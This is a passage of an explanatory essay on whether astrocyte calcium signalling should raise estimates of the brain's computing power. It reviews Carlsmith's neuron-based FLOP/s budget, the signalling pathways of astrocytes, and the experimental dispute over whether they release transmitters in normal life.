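# Astrocyte calcium signaling and what it adds to estimates of the brain's computing power

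## The computing budget to which astrocytes might be added

Astrocytes are branching brain cells that belong to the glia, the non-neuronal cells that neuroscientists long thought of mainly as maintenance cells. Their fine processes surround blood vessels and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Astrocytes also respond to the activity around them with calcium transients, which are temporary rises in calcium inside the cell or one small part of it. A transient may lead the astrocyte to release substances that change how nearby synapses work.

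Since at least the 1980s, people have tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Most counted only the signals that neurons send through synapses. If astrocytes also process information, those estimates may be too low. The most careful public derivation of a neuron-only figure is in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

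### Neurons, spikes and operations

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fiber called the axon that carries signals away. The neuron's membrane maintains a voltage between its inside and its outside. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down the axon to its endings. The spike lets calcium into the endings, which triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap at the junction between the two neurons, called a synapse, and raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. Modelers usually summarize the expected size of that change in a single number, the synaptic weight. Most estimates of the brain's computing power count each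 arrival of a spike at a synapse, called a "spike through a synapse".

The calcium signals in this account are neuronal. Astrocyte calcium transients are a different signal and are usually much slower.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a computer's speed. A V100 graphics processor, which cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10^17. Using this unit for the brain assumes only that enough floating-point arithmetic can reproduce what the brain does, not that the brain itself does such arithmetic.

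Besides performing enough FLOP/s, a machine needs enough memory to store the model's state and enough bandwidth to move data, both of which Carlsmith assumes it has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites a model that has already run on 14,012 graphics processors with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses, though such models leave out some of the brain's biology.

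### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. The mechanistic method influences his result most and is the only one with an obvious place for astrocytes. It estimates the computation needed to run a model of the brain's biological mechanisms with just enough detail to reproduce the brain's performance on cognitive tasks.

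A simulation that followed every molecule would need an absurd amount of computing power, so the modeler has to decide what to leave out. Carlsmith's rule is to look at signals between cells, because a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it affects the signals that cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can drop or summarize everything else in the cell. The same rule applies to astrocytes, so most of their internal chemistry can be left out unless it changes what neurons or other cells receive.

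The total then has three terms:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling mechanisms

Standard neuron signaling covers the effects of spikes at synapses and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to synapses and neurons. The last term covers astrocytes, slower chemical messengers, direct electrical contacts between cells and a few other candidates, but excludes any influence of astrocytes on learning that is already counted under learning.

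Under this method, a model succeeds if it produces the right outputs for its inputs, whether or not it copies the brain's inner workings. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that meets a stricter standard by implementing the same internal causal dynamics as the original at some chosen level of detail. An emulation might have to include astrocytes even if a machine could match human performance without them.

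### Deriving the baseline budget

The first quantity in the budget is the number of synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

The next quantity is the rate at which spikes arrive. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several older estimates assumed an average of about that rate. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and they may well overstate the average, because electrodes tend to find the busy cells. The brain's energy use sets a more persuasive limit. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, which found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

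The last factor is the number of operations per spike. In the simplest model, a spike through a synapse adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. In a real synapse, the effect also rises and decays over time, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOPs for that alone. Carlsmith uses 100 as the high end, which covers those 40 and leaves some room for other details the simple model omits.

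| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Besides simulating synapses, a model must work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to recompute a neuron's state a thousand times per second or more, whether or not a spike arrives, so the two tasks may need roughly the same amount of computation. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which over 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17. Izhikevich's popular simplified neuron model needs about 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.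 The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane, needs about 1,200, or roughly 10^17. Zanichelli and colleagues give similar figures for both models, but they draw partly on the same 2004 paper by Izhikevich, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

For learning, Carlsmith again budgets 1 to 100 operations per spike through a synapse, but with less confidence. Several terms have upper bounds of 10^17 FLOP/s, and these add up to a few times 10^17, which makes no difference at this level of rounding. So the baseline budget for neuron signaling and learning is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a best guess near 10^15.

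That range spans a factor of 10,000, so the importance of any figure for astrocytes depends on which estimate it is added to. An extra 10^13 FLOP/s would double the lowest estimate, but add only 1 percent to the best guess and 0.01 percent to the highest estimate.

### Where the baseline could be wrong

Estimates of the brain's computing power depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s by assigning 1,000 to 10,000 operations to each neuron per firing cycle and assuming that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. The same calculation with 0.1 to 1 spike per second gives between 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP/s. No brain could supply the energy needed for the higher firing rate.

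A less obvious assumption is that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is arriving. Some simulations instead update every synapse at fixed time steps. With one-millisecond steps, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of operations per update. Modelers can avoid this for neurons by counting spikes. Astrocytes do not fire spikes, and their calcium rises and falls gradually, so the modeler must choose an update rate, and the estimated computation depends directly on that choice.

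Modeling single neurons may also take more computation than the baseline range allows for. Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2020 that they needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that running this network takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. Scaled up to the whole brain, that is about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, or about 20,000 times the top of the baseline range. Carlsmith considers the result suggestive but not strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might predict the output equally well. Overall, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

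### What the figure is for

The people interested in these numbers were mostly trying to forecast artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when affordable computers would match the brain's capacity. Critics usually object that hardware does nothing without the right software. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this objection in the 2020 forecast known as Biological Anchors. She used brain-based figures to estimate the computation needed to *train* a system with human-level abilities, then estimated when anyone could afford that much.

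Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s, which now looks much too late, though the brain estimate does not seem to be the reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30 percent a year and which turned out to be nearer 200 percent. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made the effective computation available for training grow about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the expected 3.6-fold. Growth that fast also makes the astrocyte question less important, at least for forecasters. If training requirements rise in proportion to the brain estimate, doubling the estimate delays the forecast date by less than four months, and a tenfold increase delays it by only about a year.

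The figures have other uses. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects how many AI systems with mind-like traits the world's chips could support, which requires an assumption about how much computation each individual needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) measures civilization's computing in "brain-equivalents", but states that the unit is a rough yardstick, not a claim that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

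In all of these uses, the budget estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge over the river exists to learn from. Counting its bricks shows the builder that that number is enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. Similarly, a model that follows the brain's own methods sets no lower limit on what a differently designed machine would need. Adding astrocytes to the budget therefore does not imply that a machine must have anything like them. But if the brain's performance depends on astrocytes and the budget omits them, the budget may not be enough.

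### Three questions about astrocytes

Arguments about whether astrocytes "matter" tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

- Does the astrocyte signal occur in normal life?
- Does the brain's performance depend on it?
- How much computation does it take to model?

A brain model needs to include an astrocyte signal only if the signal occurs in living animals and the brain's performance depends on it. Stimulating an astrocyte strongly in a dish may show what the cell can do, which can differ from what it does in an undisturbed brain. For performance to depend on the signal, behavior, perception or memory must suffer when the signal is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues say the importance of glia remains poorly understood, and they regard what to include in a brain model as a strictly empirical matter.

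Answering yes to both questions still wouldn't tell us how much computation astrocytes add. Suppose an office tower has a thermostat in each of its 1,000 rooms. In a hard winter the tower depends on them completely, since the pipes would burst without heating. Yet each thermostat only compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches a heater on or off. If each does this once a second, together they perform about 1,000 operations per second, while a single laptop performs billions. A computer model of everything that goes on in the tower would have to include the thermostats, but they would add almost nothing to the computation it required. If each thermostat instead ran its own weather forecast to plan the heating, the added computation could be enormous, even though the tower would need its heating no more than before.

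Carlsmith also distinguishes how important a process is from how much computation it takes to model, and credits the emphasis on this distinction to Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's own guess is that glia matter somewhat but do not raise the computing budget much. The reasoning relies on rules of thumb that, other things equal, a signal should take less computation to model if it is slow, spatially imprecise, or rare. These rules are a sensible start, but other things may not be equal, since a slow process can still involve a great many separate parts, each with complicated chemistry.

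The computing power needed to model astrocytes is the number of parts that need their own calcium value, multiplied by how many times per second the model must update each part and by how many operations each update takes. Experiments showing that mice fail a memory test when calcium signaling is blocked do not measure any of these three numbers.

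## How an astrocyte senses a synapse and acts on it

How the calcium signal works determines how many parts of an astrocyte need their own calcium value and how much arithmetic each part takes. Neuroscientists have traced the signal from the synapse into the astrocyte in some detail, but the route back to the neuron is much less certain.

### Calcium waves and the tripartite synapse

Astrocytes do not fire spikes, so electrodes gave little sign that they signaled. Dyes that glow when they bind calcium made their signals visible. In *Glutamate induces calcium waves in cultured astrocytes* (1990), Cornell-Bell, Finkbeiner and colleagues added glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, to astrocytes cultured from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Calcium inside the cells rose promptly and then oscillated. The rise often spread as a wave through one cell and into the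 next, and the paper suggested that networks of astrocytes might be a long-range signaling system.

*Astrocytes revisited* (Parpura and Verkhratsky, 2012) describes experiments showing that astrocytes respond to glutamate released by neurons, not just to glutamate from a pipette. In cultured slices of rat hippocampus, stimulating nerve fibers raised calcium in nearby astrocytes, unless the experimenters blocked glutamate receptors. The paper also describes a 1994 experiment that tested the opposite direction with bradykinin, a peptide that raises astrocyte calcium. In mixed cultures, bradykinin also raised calcium in neurons, but only in those beside astrocytes, and a glutamate blocker prevented this response. This showed that astrocytes, at least in culture, could release glutamate that neurons detected.

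The term "tripartite synapse" dates from 1999 and treats the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte process beside them as three parts of one synapse. The anatomy is fairly well established. Parpura and Verkhratsky report that astrocytes border 57 percent of the synapses in one well-studied hippocampal pathway, although they typically surround less than half of each one. Critics dispute the further claim that the astrocyte takes an active part in the synapse's signaling.

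### From transmitter to calcium

Suppose a burst of spikes reaches a glutamate synapse. Some glutamate escapes the gap between the neurons and binds to receptors on the astrocyte process. Many of these are G-protein-coupled receptors, which start a chain of reactions inside the cell instead of opening a pore themselves:

1. The receptor activates phospholipase C, an enzyme that splits a fat molecule in the membrane. One of the two pieces is IP3, a small messenger that diffuses into the cell.
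2. IP3 binds to channels in the endoplasmic reticulum, an internal compartment where the cell stores calcium. Astrocytes rely mainly on a channel called IP3R2. The channels open and calcium flows out.
3. The released calcium helps open more of these channels and also stimulates phospholipase C, so a small release can trigger a larger one.
4. At higher concentrations, calcium closes the same channels after a delay, and the release stops.
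5. Pumps return some of the calcium to the stores and push some out of the cell. If the stores run low, a sensor protein called STIM opens channels in the outer membrane, and calcium from outside refills them.

If IP3 is still present when the channels recover, the cycle can start again, which is one reason astrocyte calcium oscillates. A mathematical model of the pathway has to reproduce the fast self-amplification and the delayed shutdown.

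Which receptor starts the chain depends on age. *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling* (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026) concludes that mGluR5, the glutamate receptor long thought to start it, does very little in the healthy adult brain. Astrocytes make much less of it after the first three weeks of life. In one hippocampal pathway in adult mice, about half of the evoked calcium responses depend on the related receptors mGluR2 and mGluR3, which respond to bursts of activity rather than to single spikes. *Astroglial Glutamate Signaling and Uptake in the Hippocampus* (2018) interprets the same experiment as leaving mGluR5 a partial role. An astrocyte that detects only bursts takes far less computation to model than one that responds to every spike.

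Glutamate is not the only transmitter that raises calcium in astrocytes. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases during arousal, raises it across wide regions, and GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, also raises it. Squires and Park (2025), in *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, point out that one class of G-protein signals lowers calcium activity in neurons but raises it in astrocytes. Astrocyte calcium is therefore a poor analogue of a neuron's voltage, because excitation and inhibition push voltage in opposite directions but can both raise astrocyte calcium.

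### Calcium that enters from outside

Calcium can also enter through the outer membrane without IP3. Some receptors for glutamate and for ATP are themselves channels that let calcium in. ATP carries energy within cells and also signals between them. Another channel, TRPA1, opens spontaneously and lets in small, local amounts of calcium.

Taking up glutamate from the synapse can also itself raise calcium in the astrocyte. Each glutamate molecule brings three sodium ions in with it. The astrocyte's membrane contains an exchanger that normally lets in three sodium ions for each calcium ion it pushes out. At the astrocyte's resting voltage, this exchanger is close to its balance point, so a modest buildup of sodium inside the cell can reverse it and bring calcium in.

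A decade ago many researchers thought these routes were minor. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes* (2012) attributed astrocyte calcium almost entirely to IP3-driven release, because mice without IP3R2 had almost no calcium transients. Better imaging of the thin outer processes changed this view. *Photonics tools begin to clarify astrocyte calcium transients* (2022) reports that deleting IP3R2 reduces the frequency and size of spontaneous events in the processes by only about 60 percent. Cheli and colleagues describe an experiment in which such events persisted after the deletion but disappeared when the experimenters removed calcium from the surrounding fluid. Other groups trace some of the events to calcium leaking from mitochondria.

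Mice without IP3R2 have been the standard tool for studying what astrocyte calcium does. Their astrocytes lose nearly all calcium activity in the cell body but keep part of it near the synapses. Normal behavior in these mice is therefore evidence against a role for calcium in the cell body, but much weaker evidence against a role for calcium in the processes.

### How far a rise in calcium travels

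Most calcium rises stay within a microdomain, a part of the astrocyte where calcium can rise without rising in the rest of the cell. A microdomain is often a stretch of fine process beside one or a few synapses. As calcium spreads, pumps quickly remove it or proteins bind it, and the signal dies out if no IP3 channels are close enough to release more.

Sometimes the calcium signal spreads through the cell. In *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge*, Lines, Baraibar and colleagues (2024) stimulated the hind paws of anesthetized mice and imaged 995 astrocytes in the part of the cortex that receives touch signals. They divided each cell's branches into squares about 4 micrometers wide. Calcium rose first in the branches. When fewer than about 23 percent of the squares were active, the cell body usually stayed inactive. Above that level, the cell body tended to respond too, and calcium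 then spread back outward until about 45 percent of the squares were active. Changing the strength, frequency or duration of the stimulus did not change the threshold. In mice without IP3R2, only 4.5 percent of cell bodies responded, compared with 61 percent in normal mice.

Lines and colleagues compare this threshold to a neuron's firing threshold. The comparison is suggestive, but the astrocyte threshold looks less sharp. A single cutoff at 22.6 percent explained only 42 percent of the variation in whether cell bodies responded, and cells whose bodies did not respond still had 18.5 percent of their squares active on average. The dye also missed the finest processes. Still, if anything like this threshold exists, a model cannot treat an astrocyte's parts as wholly independent.

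A calcium rise can also spread to other astrocytes. Gap junctions, channels that directly join neighboring cells, let IP3 pass between astrocytes. Astrocytes can also release ATP, which binds to receptors on cells farther away and starts the IP3 chain there. Fujii, Maekawa and Morita (2017), in *Astrocyte calcium waves propagate proximally by gap junction*, separated the two routes by mechanically stimulating single astrocytes in culture. Nearby cells responded quickly and persistently through gap junctions, while distant cells responded slowly and briefly to ATP. In cultured adult human astrocytes, a drug that blocks ATP receptors strongly impeded calcium waves (*Extracellular ATP release predominantly mediates Ca2+ communication locally*, 2023).

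Cahill, Collard and colleagues (2024), in *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*, used a gentler stimulus than prodding a cell. In slices of mouse cortex, they used a laser to release glutamate or GABA over a patch about 5 micrometers across, for a second or less. Most of the targeted astrocytes responded, including in parts of the cell the transmitter had not reached. Most of the surrounding groups of astrocytes also responded, sometimes for minutes. When the team weakened the gap junctions, the neighbors still responded just as soon but were active for less of the time, so either the block was incomplete or another messenger also carries the signal.

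Even so, Cheli and colleagues describe the occurrence of long waves in a healthy adult brain as limited. Many astrocytes become active together when an animal is aroused, but noradrenaline reaching all of them at once could cause this without any message passing between them.

### The proposed return signal

Gliotransmission is the release by astrocytes of substances that act on neurons. Whether it happens in normal life is a matter of long dispute, but the proposed mechanisms are quite specific. Noriega-Prieto and Araque (2021), in *Sensing and Regulating Synaptic Activity by Astrocytes at Tripartite Synapse*, name glutamate, D-serine and ATP as the best-identified gliotransmitters. Their effects depend on which receptor they reach:

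| Substance | Receptor on the neuron | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate | mGluR1, on the sending neuron's ending | More transmitter release, so the synapse strengthens |
| Glutamate | NMDA receptors, on the sending neuron's ending | Long-term weakening at some cortical synapses |
| Glutamate | NMDA receptors outside the synapse | A slow inward current in the neuron |
| D-serine | NMDA receptors, at a second binding site | Helps the receptor open, which often permits long-term strengthening |
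| ATP, after conversion to adenosine | A1, on the sending neuron's ending | Less transmitter release, so the synapse weakens |

NMDA receptors are glutamate receptors that help to trigger lasting changes in synapses. They open only if a helper molecule, D-serine or glycine, binds along with glutamate. D-serine therefore helps glutamate open the receptor but can't open it alone. Researchers still disagree about whether D-serine comes mainly from astrocytes or from neurons. Adenosine forms when enzymes outside the cell strip the phosphates from ATP, and it can strengthen synapses as well as weaken them. In part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, it weakened excitatory synapses but strengthened inhibitory ones, through different receptors.

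In *Neuronal activity determines distinct gliotransmitter release from a single astrocyte*, Covelo and Araque (2018) worked with slices of mouse hippocampus and made an inhibitory neuron fire 20 times per second for 90 seconds. Its GABA raised calcium in nearby astrocytes. Excitatory synapses in the area first became more likely to release transmitter, then less likely for a longer period. Blocking mGluR1 removed only the increase, and blocking A1 removed only the decrease. Neither change occurred in mice without IP3R2. Raising calcium in a single astrocyte with light produced the same two phases, which suggests that one cell can release both the substance that causes the increase and the one that causes the decrease.

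This demonstrates the proposed pathway very clearly, but the samples were small (five neurons in the main experiment) and the stimulation was prolonged and artificial.

An astrocyte can also carry an effect from one synapse to others. An active neuron may release endocannabinoids, cannabis-like messengers made by the brain, which weaken the synapses that feed into it. They also raise calcium in the astrocyte, which may then release glutamate and strengthen nearby synapses. A model that treats each synapse separately would leave out this effect.

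Biologists also disagree about how the substances get out. *Calcium signaling in astrocytes and gliotransmitter release* (Goenaga, Araque and colleagues, 2023) lists several routes for glutamate alone, including vesicles (small packets that fuse with the membrane, as in neurons) and various channels, some of which do not need calcium. The route matters for estimates of computing power mainly because it affects when release happens and how much comes out. The number of cells involved may matter more. *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS* (2023) reports that only a subpopulation of astrocytes has the equipment to release glutamate from vesicles. If so, a model could leave that kind of release out of the other astrocytes.

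### Slow inward currents

Some of the most direct evidence of astrocytes acting on neurons comes from slow inward currents, occasional pulses of positive charge flowing into a neuron. *Astrocytic Actions on Extrasynaptic Neuronal Currents* (Pál, 2015) collects measurements from several brain regions. The currents take 13 to 332 milliseconds to rise, compared with 1 to 6 milliseconds for the smallest ordinary synaptic currents, and can be more than ten times as large. They pass through NMDA receptors outside the synapse, many of which contain the NR2B subunit, and drugs that block these receptors abolish the currents.

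The evidence that astrocytes trigger slow inward currents is fairly good. The currents continue when experimenters stop neurons from firing or from releasing vesicles, and they become more frequent when astrocyte calcium is raised. They sometimes appear in neighboring neurons at the same moment, so one release of glutamate may briefly synchronize a small group. In brain slices, Lines and colleagues found that the currents became more frequent only once astrocyte activity had passed the threshold at which calcium spreads through the whole cell. But raising calcium is not always enough. In one hippocampal study, activating either of two receptors raised astrocyte calcium, yet only one produced the currents. A model that triggers release whenever calcium crosses a fixed level may therefore be too simple.

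Csemer, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Astrocyte‐ and NMDA receptor‐dependent slow inward currents differently contribute to synaptic plasticity*, studied these currents in both human and mouse cortex, so they are not limited to rodents. They are rare, with spontaneous rates in Pál's survey ranging from about one every 100 minutes to about three per minute in each neuron. In the baseline budget, the same neuron receives 100 to 10,000 spikes per second through its synapses. Adding the currents to a simulated neuron would take almost no computation, and any substantial computation would go into working out when the astrocyte releases glutamate.

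### Influence without gliotransmission

Suppose the critics are right and astrocytes release no transmitters in normal life. They would still affect synapses in at least three ways.

Astrocytes do about 80 percent of glutamate removal, by Parpura and Verkhratsky's estimate. Between signals, they help keep glutamate outside cells near 25 nanomolar, roughly 40,000 times below its peak in an active synapse. *NMDA receptor mediated tonic excitatory currents are elicited by EAAT inhibition* (2026) shows that blocking this uptake with a drug causes a steady excitatory current through the NMDA receptors of human cortical neurons. As long as uptake works at a constant rate, a model can include its effect in the fixed numbers that describe how each synaptic current rises and decays, which the baseline budget already covers. If heavy activity lets glutamate spill over to neighboring synapses, the model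 may need to track the changing glutamate level in each small region of tissue separately.

Astrocytes also control potassium outside neurons. Neurons lose potassium when they fire, and a buildup outside brings nearby neurons closer to firing. Astrocytes take up the excess and spread it through their gap junctions. Squires and Park describe recordings in which potassium and glutamate uptake changed the voltage of astrocytes' fine processes during synaptic activity. Since glutamate uptake depends on voltage, a busy synapse could slow the removal of its own glutamate through a local astrocyte signal that doesn't involve calcium.

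Finally, astrocytes move and change shape. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* (2014) notes that in parts of the hypothalamus, they cover less of the synapses during lactation. With less cover, more glutamate can reach neighboring synapses. Squires and Park cite studies in which exercise, richer surroundings and memory formation made the processes of mouse astrocytes branch more, and another study in which astrocytes engulfed and removed whole synapses.

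Even without gliotransmission, a model might still need astrocyte calcium, because calcium also helps regulate uptake and the shape of the astrocyte's processes. But the model would have to compute different things. If the amount of a synapse that the astrocyte covers changes over days, the model could store it as one number per synapse and update it only occasionally, which would take a lot of memory but very little arithmetic.

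## Judging whether astrocytes release transmitters in normal life

Everyone in this dispute accepts that experimenters can make astrocytes release transmitters. Fiacco and McCarthy (2018), in *Multiple Lines of Evidence Indicate That Gliotransmission Does Not Occur under Physiological Conditions*, grant that they can do so themselves, but they doubt that ordinary brain activity ever triggers this release. If they are right, there is much less reason to include astrocytes in estimates of the brain's computing power.

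### What a convincing experiment needs

To show that astrocytes signal to neurons, an experimenter has to stimulate only the astrocytes. Most drugs that excite astrocytes also bind to neurons, so a change in the neurons may come directly from the drug. The stimulus should also resemble natural events in a living brain in strength, duration and location.

Other experiments block transmitter release from astrocytes and test which functions are lost. These experiments don't require artificial stimulation of astrocytes, but the block must affect only astrocytes. Neurons release far more transmitter, so a block that also affects even a few neurons could cause the whole loss.

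It also helps to see the transmitter leave the astrocyte. Most studies have inferred release from a change in a nearby neuron, but something else could have caused that change.

### The case against

Fiacco and McCarthy find most of the methods behind the evidence for transmitter release crude. Experimenters have prodded astrocytes, forced large changes in their voltage, released calcium or IP3 inside them, and soaked whole slices in drugs that bind to many cell types. Savtchouk and Volterra (2018), in *Gliotransmission*, cite an experiment in support of release in which Volterra's group electrically stimulated an astrocyte in a slice of hippocampus. A nearby neuron then received more spontaneous synaptic currents, unless the experimenters had first filled the astrocyte with a toxin that stops vesicles from fusing. The stimulus and the toxin both targeted one cell, but astrocytes in a living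 brain don't receive electrical stimulation like this.

Supporters of gliotransmission often explain failed experiments by saying that calcium has to rise in just the right place and at the right time. Fiacco and McCarthy reply that methods with little control over where and when calcium rises would then be unlikely to work, yet those are the methods that produce gliotransmission.

They put more trust in selective methods, including the ones they used with Cendra Agulhon in *Hippocampal Short- and Long-Term Plasticity Are Not Modulated by Astrocyte Ca2+ Signaling* (2010). That experiment used two lines of mice. In one, the astrocytes carried MrgA1, a receptor astrocytes don't normally have, so that a compound that binds to it would excite astrocytes but not neurons. The other line lacked the calcium channel IP3R2.

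The team recorded from the much-studied synapses between hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1. They measured excitatory transmission and long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists use as a model of memory. According to the UNC School of Medicine's *Dr. Ken McCarthy's lab publishes in Science*, neither raising astrocyte calcium nor abolishing it affected transmission or plasticity.

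Savtchouk and Volterra, whose article appeared alongside Fiacco and McCarthy's, have a good answer to the half of the experiment that used mice without IP3R2. These mice keep some calcium activity near the synapses. They lose the most in the cell body, which Volterra's group later found accounts for no more than 3 percent of an astrocyte's normal calcium activity.

Later experiments also make the negative result from mice without IP3R2 less clear-cut. Savtchouk and Volterra cite a 2012 study by Navarrete and colleagues, in which a form of LTP that depends on acetylcholine disappeared in these mice at the same CA3-to-CA1 synapses. *Impairments in remote memory caused by the lack of type 2 IP3 receptors* (2019) reports a plasticity defect in hippocampal slices from such mice, and adding D-serine prevented it. To test whether astrocytes also use other types of IP3 receptor, Sherwood and colleagues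 (2017), in *Astrocytic IP3Rs*, filled single astrocytes with heparin, which blocks every type. Calcium activity in the astrocytes' processes fell sharply and LTP weakened, but D-serine restored LTP.

The answer to the MrgA1 experiment is weaker. Stimulating that receptor raised calcium steadily for minutes through most of the astrocyte's core, whereas natural calcium signals are mostly brief and scattered. Savtchouk and Volterra point to a 2001 experiment in which oscillating calcium made astrocytes release transmitter repeatedly, while a sustained rise did so only once. A skeptic can still argue that such a large rise should mask the natural signal and so change LTP. Savtchouk and Volterra reply that nobody knows how much it disrupted calcium in the fine processes. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the natural signal survived.

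So the 2010 result still holds, but it shows only that one form of LTP does not need the calcium that comes through IP3R2, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

Calcium alone may not be enough to trigger release. *Calcium Signaling and Gliotransmission in Normal vs. Reactive Astrocytes*, from the skeptics' side, proposed that release also requires inflammatory molecules, which healthy tissue may have too little of. Volterra's group partly agrees. In *Astrocyte control of the entorhinal cortex‐dentate gyrus circuit*, Di Castro and Volterra (2021) report that glutamate release in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that receives input from the cortex, depends on the inflammatory molecule TNF-alpha. But they argue that a healthy brain has enough of it, and that inflammation adds so much that release gets out of control.

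### D-serine and the question of who makes it

Also in 2010, Henneberger, Papouin and colleagues reported what looked like the opposite of Agulhon's result at the same synapses (*Long term potentiation depends on release of D-serine from astrocytes*). They filled single astrocytes with a solution that held calcium steady, at 50 to 80 nanomolar according to *d-Serine's Journey Between Stars and Synapses* (Mountadem, Oliet and Panatier, 2025). NMDA receptors at synapses within the filled astrocyte's territory then responded less, and LTP failed. Adding D-serine to the slice restored both the receptor responses and LTP.

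The team then filled an astrocyte with part of the tetanus toxin, which cuts proteins that vesicles need in order to fuse with the cell's outer membrane. LTP failed again, but only within the treated astrocyte's territory. It was normal in the territories of neighboring astrocytes, which the toxin could not enter through gap junctions. Filling an astrocyte with a drug that blocked D-serine production also suppressed LTP.

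The block was very selective, because a pipette confined it to a single astrocyte. But nobody saw D-serine leave the cell, and the rescue is weaker evidence than it seems. Synaptic NMDA receptors normally have less D-serine than they can use, so adding more could strengthen them regardless of what had weakened them. Fiacco and McCarthy also include the use of calcium-absorbing chemicals among the techniques they consider unsubtle.

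A more serious challenge is that astrocytes may not be the main source of D-serine. *The rise and fall of the d-serine-mediated gliotransmission hypothesis* (2016) cites results from several laboratories showing that serine racemase, the enzyme that makes D-serine, occurs almost entirely in neurons. *Astroglial versus Neuronal D-Serine: Fact Checking* (2017), by the four scientists behind the 2010 experiment, disputes this.

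Much of the later evidence fits both views. Astrocytes make L-serine, the raw material for D-serine, from glucose, and Goenaga and colleagues describe how astrocytes can pass it to neurons. Mountadem and colleagues report that mice develop synaptic and memory deficits when an enzyme needed to make L-serine is removed from their astrocytes alone. That result would be expected whether astrocytes convert the L-serine to D-serine themselves or neurons take it up and convert it.

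The single-cell experiments are harder to explain if neurons supply all the D-serine. Neither a toxin that stops vesicle fusion in one astrocyte nor a serine racemase blocker inside that astrocyte should stop neurons from making D-serine, unless the blocker leaks out. Mountadem and colleagues add that deleting cannabinoid receptors from astrocytes alone lowers the D-serine available at synapses and impairs LTP. Their review draws mainly on their own laboratory's work, and Oliet also co-wrote the 2010 paper, so the review represents one side of the dispute.

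A newer experiment, *d-Cycloserine enhances the bidirectional range of NMDAR-dependent hippocampal synaptic plasticity* (2024), also concludes that astrocytes are the most probable source of D-serine, and that level of confidence seems about right. The supply of D-serine also varies with how awake the animal is, as Mountadem and colleagues note, so two laboratories that prepare slices at different times of day might get different results from the same experiment.

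### The disputed dnSNARE mice

To study whole animals, where filling astrocytes one at a time doesn't work, many researchers have relied on dnSNARE mice. SNAREs are the proteins that pull a vesicle and the cell's outer membrane together until they fuse. The mice carry a gene for a piece of SNARE protein that blocks this fusion, and in principle only astrocytes switch the gene on.

Pascual, Casper and colleagues (2005) introduced the mice in *Astrocytic Purinergic Signaling Coordinates Synaptic Networks*. They concluded that adenosine from astrocytic ATP normally suppresses synaptic transmission, which leaves synapses more room to strengthen during LTP. Ken McCarthy, a co-author, later helped write the case against gliotransmission.

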